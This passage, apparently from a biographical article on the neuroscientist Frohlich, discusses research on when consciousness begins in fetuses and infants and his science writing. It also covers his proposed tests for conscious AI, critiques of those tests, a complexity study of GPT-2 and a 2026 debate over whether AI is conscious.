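The cluster gives a rough upper limit, an age by which consciousness is probably present. Frohlich takes the lower limit from anatomy. The thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, passes signals from every sense except smell to the cortex. Its fibres gather just below the cortex for some weeks and connect with it about 24 to 26 weeks into pregnancy. Before that, almost nothing from the senses reaches the cortex. In *Not with a "zap" but with a "beep"* (2023), Frohlich, Bayne and colleagues give 26 weeks as the earliest likely start of consciousness, because most theories of consciousness require the thalamus and cortex to work together.

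Frohlich also points to infants given spinal anaesthesia, which blocks most sensations from the body. Their EEG begins to resemble that of sleep, so a young brain seems to need incoming signals to stay awake. A fetal brain is even less mature and probably needs them at least as much.

This limit fails if consciousness doesn't need the cortex. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has suggested that structures below the cortex might be enough for awareness of pain. Frohlich replies that this is not the consensus view, but that doesn't show it is wrong. Frohlich also leaves some room for a very different kind of consciousness to start earlier. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has described this "contentless" consciousness, which has no sensations or any sense of time or space. It is hard to see how anyone could test for it in a fetus.

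Even after 26 weeks, a fetus may spend little time awake, because chemicals in the womb are sedating. In Moser's fetal study, however, the older fetuses with the most variable heart rates responded clearly to broken patterns, while those with the least variable showed no detectable response. Moser and colleagues take this as evidence against the assumption that fetuses are mostly asleep.

Frohlich notes that the evidence for fetal consciousness comes almost entirely from the last three months of pregnancy, after the legal limit for abortion in the vast majority of places that allow it, and adds that this evidence would not and should not restrict access to abortion.

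### A beep instead of a magnetic pulse

To narrow the gap between 26 weeks of pregnancy and five months after birth, researchers need a measurement that works in very young brains. The perturbational complexity index works well in adults. Researchers nickname it "zap and zip" because they zap the cortex with a magnetic pulse and then compress the response like a computer file. Frohlich and Bayne consider the pulse unethical in infants, so Frohlich and colleagues proposed a "beep and zip" version that uses a sound, a flash of light or a smell instead.

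The calculation could largely follow the one for adults:

1. Play the sound many times, record the response with many sensors and average the results.
2. Make a grid of places and moments. Write 1 wherever activity differs significantly from its level before the sound, and 0 everywhere else.
3. Compress the grid with the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, and correct the result for the number of ones.

The grid compresses well if only one small area responds, because it is then mostly zeros, or if the whole cortex responds in the same way at the same time. A high score requires a response that spreads widely and differs from place to place, as integrated information theory would predict for a conscious brain.

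A magnetic pulse acts on the cortex directly, but a sound used in its place has to pass through the ears and the thalamus first. A deaf infant could therefore get a low score while fully conscious. Light or smell would avoid the problem of deafness, but a fetus's senses are all immature, so a low score would still be hard to interpret. As of late 2024, nobody had properly computed the index from infants' responses.

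### The complexity study of 2024

Frohlich led a study of how complex the brain's responses to sound are before and after birth. Complexity fell as the brain matured, particularly in male fetuses, although the team had expected it to rise. Helmholtz Munich attributed this in a press release to the maturing brain becoming more ordered, which leaves it fewer ways of responding to the same sound.

The result is a problem for using complexity as a sign of consciousness. If more complexity always meant more consciousness, a fetus would become less conscious as it approached birth, which neither camp believes.

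The measurement may explain the conflict. The study reduced each brain's response to a single signal, so it could measure variety over time but not how different regions work together. An immature brain may also respond more erratically, which would raise its score. A full beep index might still rise with age. Studies of infants' spontaneous EEG suggest that complexity grows around birth, and they generally find more of it in active sleep, the infant counterpart of REM sleep, than in quiet sleep. Frohlich and Bayne think only further studies can resolve the conflict.

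Another possibility is that complexity works well for comparing two states of the same brain, as in the sleeping and waking children of the 2020 study, but badly for comparing brains of different ages. If so, researchers couldn't apply a cut-off from adults to a fetus. Comparing the same infant awake and in quiet sleep would help only if the infant is conscious when awake, which the two camps dispute.

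The Psyche essay considers a biological reason why consciousness might start late. In newborns, GABA may excite some neurons instead of inhibiting them, which could reduce complexity until GABA's effect reverses weeks or months after birth. Frohlich doubts that this reversal matters for consciousness, partly because nobody has shown that it causes the observed changes in complexity.

### Where the debate stands

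Frohlich predicts in the essay that consciousness begins "sometime near birth – if not a bit earlier". One argument that it begins at birth is that a baby outside the womb suddenly has to cope with the world and may need awareness to do so. An older Scientific American article, *When Does Consciousness Arise?*, similarly describes separation from the placenta as rousing the baby, which then begins to experience life.

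In the 2026 survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, the most common answer to when consciousness begins was somewhat before birth. This is expert opinion, and there is still little experimental evidence behind it. The 2026 meta-analysis *The functional foetal brain* confirms that fetuses' brains respond to sounds and light in the last three months of pregnancy, but it does not establish whether fetuses experience anything.

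In 2017, Vincent Reid and colleagues at Lancaster shone three lights, arranged like two eyes and a mouth, into the womb and saw fetuses turn their heads to follow them. A team in Turin later found that fetuses also follow such lights with their eyes. Frohlich told BBC Science Focus that nobody really agrees whether the fetus sees something like a face or just a smudge.

Wearable MEG sensors may make it easier to get better recordings of newborns. The Tübingen scanner works better with sleeping babies, because awake, active babies often don't finish a session or move too much for the data to be usable. Corvilain et al. (2025) placed wearable sensors close to the scalps of one-month-olds and found clear responses to tones, including in a series where every fourth tone was odd. That series tested only simple oddities, but researchers might be able to use the same sensors to repeat the full local-global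 test in more babies who are awake. They could then check the late response that Moser's group found in its five most active infants.

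## Science writing and a proposed test for conscious AI

Frohlich began writing for general readers while still a PhD student, and has written about the brain, sleep, eclipses and machines. He did much of his early writing for Knowing Neurons, a neuroscience education website staffed by volunteers.

### Knowing Neurons

Kate Fehlhaber founded Knowing Neurons as a neuroscience graduate student, but accounts differ on when and where. Her biography on the site gives 2011, the year she entered the University of Southern California; she didn't move to UCLA until 2013. On its page about Knowing Neurons, UCLA gives the year as 2012 and credits only UCLA students. The Society for Neuroscience credits students at both universities, which fits Fehlhaber's history better.

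In 2016 the society gave the team its Next Generation Award for outreach. In its announcement, the society named Fehlhaber, Frohlich and the designer Joo Yeun Lee, and praised the site's use of images, infographics and animations to explain complicated ideas. According to UCLA, the site has a readership of more than a million a year.

Frohlich was a senior editor before he succeeded Fehlhaber as editor-in-chief. The usual date for the handover is 2017, and undated biographies support it. Neuronline's *Kate Fehlhaber* lists her as editor-in-chief during a postdoctoral job, so the handover came after her 2017 doctorate. The Creativity Post calls Frohlich editor-in-chief while he was a PhD student, so he took over before finishing his doctorate in 2018. He still had the post in March 2019, and Alexa Erdogan took over that year.

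### Essays for general readers

Knowing Neurons has been a partner of the magazine Aeon since 2016, and Aeon publishes some of its writers' articles. Frohlich's work also appeared on several other sites, and much of it is about how the brain works. The Creativity Post lists pieces on why complexity matters in neuroscience, what information looks like in the brain and how to reverse engineer the brain. In another piece, Frohlich and Dave Farina reject the popular idea that people are either left-brained or right-brained. Frohlich's blog for Psychology Today, "Consciousness, Self-Organization, and Neuroscience", had a similar focus.

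Frohlich's essays on sleep are more practical. In one on Big Think, Frohlich argues that Western societies are wrong to encourage people to sleep less, given what researchers know about sleep deprivation. Another essay there is about cuteness, which Frohlich considers powerful even though cute things are usually weak and fragile. In a third, Frohlich explains why particle colliders inspire both wonder and fear.

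Frohlich's later essays for Nautilus cover a wider range of subjects. In January 2022 he described losing the sense of having a body in a sensory deprivation tank. In July 2023 he asked whether an industrial civilization could have existed on Earth before humans, using archaeology and geology to consider what trace our own species will leave. His April 2024 essay on total eclipses is about the value of feeling insignificant. His 2024 Psyche essay on the beginnings of consciousness is the closest to his research.

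### Two tests for a conscious AI

Frohlich's essay *Here's How We'll Know an AI Is Conscious* appeared in Nautilus on 4 March 2019, when he was working in Monti's laboratory. It starts from the philosophical zombie, an imagined being made famous by the philosopher David Chalmers that behaves like a person but has no experience. According to the zombie argument, if such beings are conceivable, physical facts about the brain cannot fully explain consciousness. Explaining why there is experience at all is known as the "hard problem".

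A zombie lacks qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Frohlich holds that nobody can convey a quale to someone who has never had it. A person born blind won't learn what red looks like from even a good description of blood and roses. Frohlich therefore doubts that a zombie could reflect on experiences it doesn't have, and he bases two tests on this doubt.

The first is to watch for an AI that asks about experience without prompting, for instance why red feels like red and not like something else. The reasoning has three premises:

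1. The AI asks such a question unprompted.
2. It did not copy the question from people, nobody programmed it to ask, and the question was not random noise.
3. A system without experience could not come up with such a question by itself.

Frohlich concludes that people should then "seriously consider" that the AI might be conscious.

In the second test, a company keeps an AI on a local network, away from everything people have written about consciousness, and interviews it with questions such as "What if my red is your blue?" An AI with visual experience might play with the idea. One without it might object that red and blue are different wavelengths of light, or misunderstand the question and ask what would happen if "my red is your hamburger". Since an AI's qualia might be nothing like ours, Frohlich thinks the best question is the hard problem of consciousness. If that problem makes sense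 to the AI, "we've likely found artificial consciousness".

This conclusion is stronger than the one from the first test, but the evidence for it is arguably weaker. In an interview, the examiner supplies the idea, so the AI only has to understand it. The third premise would have to be that a system without experience couldn't even follow the question, and the essay gives no separate argument for this.

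### Could an unfeeling machine ask?

The third premise is the most controversial. The essay quotes Chalmers's answer from a podcast with the neuroscientist Sam Harris. Chalmers said he could easily conceive of a system that talks about consciousness without being conscious, and could even entertain the idea that Harris was such a system.

In the strict version of the thought experiment, a zombie is a physical duplicate of a person. The same brain activity moves its mouth, so it asks all the questions that a person would. A commenter on SelfAwarePatterns, a blog that discussed the essay in March 2019, therefore objected that anyone who expects zombies to behave differently has misunderstood Chalmers. (The commenter also considers zombies impossible.)

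The objection is right about Chalmers, but it doesn't defeat the test. An AI isn't a physical duplicate of anyone. Frohlich also only needs it to be unlikely that an unfeeling machine would ask about qualia, and Chalmers says only that one can imagine it doing so.

The bigger problem is that the essay offers little evidence that this is unlikely. Its main support is an analogy with patient LS, a man deaf from birth who can tell some sounds apart without hearing anything. If such a person asked whether a sound had "a weird sort of brassiness", people would suspect that he could hear after all. But that suspicion relies on knowing that most people who talk this way can hear, and there is no comparable group of machines known to be conscious.

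An unfeeling machine might also have its own reason to ask. A robot could have a camera and a second system that monitors it, receiving the labels "red" and "green" but none of the measurements behind them. The monitor could report that the two differ, but not how. Asking why red is the way it is would be a sensible response to this gap, whether or not the robot experiences anything. SelfAwarePatterns makes the related point that an AI would need a model of its own internal processing before it could wonder about its consciousness. An unprompted question would be good evidence of such a model, but evidence of experience only to the extent that the two occur together.

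The blog also disputes two assumptions it attributes to the essay. The first is that engineers might make a conscious AI by accident, which it called "profoundly unlikely" because even navigating a house took so much engineering. This argument is weaker now that language models have picked up many abilities that nobody designed one by one, though that doesn't show that experience could arise in the same way. The second assumption is that a system is either conscious or not. If consciousness comes in degrees, researchers would suspect that machines had some of it long before one asked about qualia, and a yes-or-no test would come late.

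### Why language models can't take the test

In 2019 Frohlich thought intelligent conversation might be "only a decade or two away". Models trained on enormous amounts of human writing achieved it within about four years. These models can discuss the hard problem fluently, but they could have learned to do so from people, so the second premise fails for them.

Frohlich foresaw part of this problem when he warned that an AI could pick up such questions by reading papers about consciousness. Keeping a language model on a local network doesn't solve it, because the model has already learned from such text during training. Researchers would have to train a new model from scratch on data that excludes this material.

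Removing philosophy papers from the training data would be easier than removing every remark about how things look, hurt or taste, because novels, poems, medical advice and everyday conversation are full of them. A model trained on these remarks can piece together a convincing way of talking about experience, but one trained without them may not have the words to understand the interview. An AI that learned mainly from its own cameras and microphones would be a fairer subject for the test, though it would still need some language.

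The other two explanations in the second premise, chance and programming, are also harder to exclude than they look. Chance is easier to exclude than programming, because an AI that produced a question at random probably couldn't keep up a sensible conversation about it. Developers don't write a language model's answers line by line, but they reward some kinds of answer during training, which can unintentionally affect how the model talks about itself.

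The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner have proposed a similar test, the AI Consciousness Test. As Udell and Schwitzgebel describe it in *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem*, researchers first keep the AI from learning about consciousness and ideas derived from it, such as souls, ghosts and reincarnation. They then see whether it can come up with these ideas and discuss them fluently. This is harder for the AI than Frohlich's interview, because it has to invent ideas such as swapping bodies rather than follow a question about colours. Isolating the AI is just as difficult in both tests.

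Udell and Schwitzgebel object that such a test would persuade few people and be useful only to those with moderate doubt. People who think consciousness requires a biological brain will regard a pass as a clever performance, and people who already attribute consciousness to sophisticated machines don't need the test. The same objection applies to Frohlich's tests, but it concerns how many people they would persuade more than whether their logic is sound. The audience may also be larger than Udell and Schwitzgebel suggest. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, cited in Schwitzgebel's book *AI and Consciousness*, 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. Many of them evidently don't think a biological brain is necessary, though they might still reject this kind of test.

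### What failing would mean

Newborns, patients with covert consciousness and many of the children with Angelman syndrome whom Frohlich studied would fail both of his tests because they don't speak. Adults with normal colour vision might also give the "wrong" answer about wavelengths, especially if they had studied physics. The hamburger answer isn't a sure sign of misunderstanding the question either, because in people with synaesthesia one sense triggers experiences in another. Frohlich wrote about synaesthesia in a 2016 Knowing Neurons article, "Garbage Smells Green and Gunshots Are Rainbows".

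The essay allows for some of this. If an AI doesn't understand the questions, Frohlich concludes only that evidence of an inner life "is lacking".

This limits how far the tests can serve their ethical purpose. Frohlich wants them because people need to know whether an AI is conscious to judge whether unplugging it is ethical. He compares unplugging an AI to withdrawing care from a patient who is aware but can't respond. Passing a test would be a reason for caution, but failing one would not show that unplugging is harmless, just as a patient's silence doesn't show that they feel nothing. The comparison is imperfect because engineers can save many AI systems and restart them later from the same state, while a patient's death is permanent.

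Frohlich did not expect conversation to be enough. He predicted in the essay that researchers would also apply theories of consciousness to a computer's wiring diagram, and would have to relate the results to the AI's performance in something like a Turing test. Monti's laboratory did much the same for patients, comparing brain measurements with behaviour at the bedside.

### From infants to machines

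Frohlich's work on infants suggests another approach. He told BBC Science Focus that if scientists could say at what age human consciousness begins, "we could extrapolate to other systems", using the criteria by which they had determined that age.

In that case the test would depend on the criteria, and the age would add little. Suppose researchers settled on 26 weeks of pregnancy because the thalamus connects to the cortex then. A computer has neither, so they would need to know what the connection does for consciousness before they could look for an equivalent. Many other things in the brain change during the same months, and researchers couldn't tell from the age alone which change mattered.

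The behavioural markers also work poorly for AI, because a programmer could write a few lines of code that pass the local-global test, and nobody would think the code was conscious. In people, the response tends to disappear along with consciousness, but nothing similar links it to experience in software. A test that requires several such markers is more demanding, but engineers could build in each one separately.

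Complexity looks more promising because researchers can calculate it for almost any signal. In *Beyond mimicry* (2025), Niazi proposes adapting perturbational complexity to machines as part of a set of tests that also covers agency and the broad sharing of information within the system. Disturbing an artificial network and recording its response is much easier than sending a magnetic pulse into a brain, but the resulting score is hard to interpret.

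### Complexity in a damaged network

Hassan Ugail of the University of Bradford and Newton Howard of the Rochester Institute of Technology applied a score based on brain research to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. According to a Bradford press release that WNY Chamber republished, the score sometimes rose after they damaged the model, even though its output clearly got worse.

The paper behind this claim gives it less support. Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, recorded 128 channels of activity while GPT-2 generated 256 tokens (words or parts of words). They combined two measurements. One reflects how long fluctuations in the activity stay correlated, and the other reflects how much the channels drift in and out of step. They ran 15 trials in each of five conditions:

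| Condition | Score, all recorded layers | Score, early layers only |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, structured reasoning | 0.411 | 0.196 |
| Intact, repetitive output | −0.575 | −0.787 |
| Intact, very random word choice | −0.194 | −0.048 |
| Some attention heads removed | 0.167 | 0.444 |
| Noise added to the weights | 0.191 | 0.194 |

Attention heads are the parts of the network that determine how much weight each earlier word gets. The damaged models scored lower than the intact one on the reasoning task when all the recorded layers were included, though neither difference was statistically significant. The score rose only when the researchers removed attention heads and looked at the early layers alone.

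Even that rise is hard to interpret. The researchers removed heads from layers 20 to 23, but the early-layer recordings came from layers 1 and 4, which run before the damaged layers. Ugail and Howard suggest that the damaged model wrote different text, which changed the activity in the early layers when the model read it back. They also leave the relation between the score and output quality to future work, so the paper doesn't show that the score rose while performance fell.

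The score was also never well established as a measure of consciousness. Ugail and Howard (2025), in *Quantifying the Dynamics of Consciousness using Hierarchical Integration, Organised Complexity and Metastability*, tested an earlier version with three components, mostly on simulated EEG. The real EEG came from one night's sleep of one healthy person, whose score was highest in wakefulness, lower in REM sleep and lowest in a stage of non-REM sleep. For GPT-2, they dropped the third component because the recordings were too short. They also scaled the remaining two relative to the other trials, so zero is the average of the experiment. No score on this scale could mark the point where consciousness begins, and the 2026 paper stresses that the index doesn't measure consciousness.

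In the clearest result, an intact model scored much lower when the researchers made its word choice very random than when it reasoned normally. According to the release, such changes are a reason to distrust the measure, since anyone can raise or lower the score by changing a setting. But a human brain's complexity also changes between sleep and waking, while its basic structure stays the same. Researchers can check a person's score against reports and behaviour, but they have no such check for any state of GPT-2, so they cannot calibrate its score, just as they cannot for newborns.

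Schleisman and Levin, in *On the Conflation of Consciousness and Cognitive Complexity*, question the more basic assumption that consciousness emerges from complex matter. If that assumption is wrong, complexity could still correlate with consciousness in human brains without being evidence of it in machines.

### The 2026 dispute over AI

In October 2026, the neuroscientist Anil Seth, the philosopher Ned Block and Giulio Tononi, whose theory inspired much of the work on complexity, published *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* in Nature. They argue that intelligence is not enough for experience, challenge the view that the right computation is sufficient for consciousness, and draw on theories that tie consciousness to what a system is made of. They conclude that researchers should assume by default that AI is not conscious. In Tononi's theory, complexity is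 only a proxy for the way a system's physical parts affect one another, so the same complexity score in a brain and in a computer needn't mean the same thing.

The neuroscientist Steve Fleming replied on 1 December. In *Unconscious by default?*, Fleming (2026) objects that Seth and colleagues define intelligence so broadly, as "doing, or performing functions", that anything a scientist could measure in an AI counts as intelligence. He says this rules out conscious AI by argument, before any experiment begins. Fleming prefers to study the functions that differ between conscious and unconscious processing in people, such as metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own mental states. He thinks research should determine whether these functions depend on biology.

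If an AI asked why red feels like red, as in Frohlich's first test, Seth and colleagues would probably see a sign of greater intelligence. Fleming might see evidence of metacognition, which would make the question at least relevant to consciousness. Fleming also doubts that consciousness settles how people should treat a machine. Moral status may depend instead on features of living things, such as their frailty and their need to keep themselves alive. If so, people still wouldn't know whether it was wrong to switch off an AI that passed Frohlich's test.
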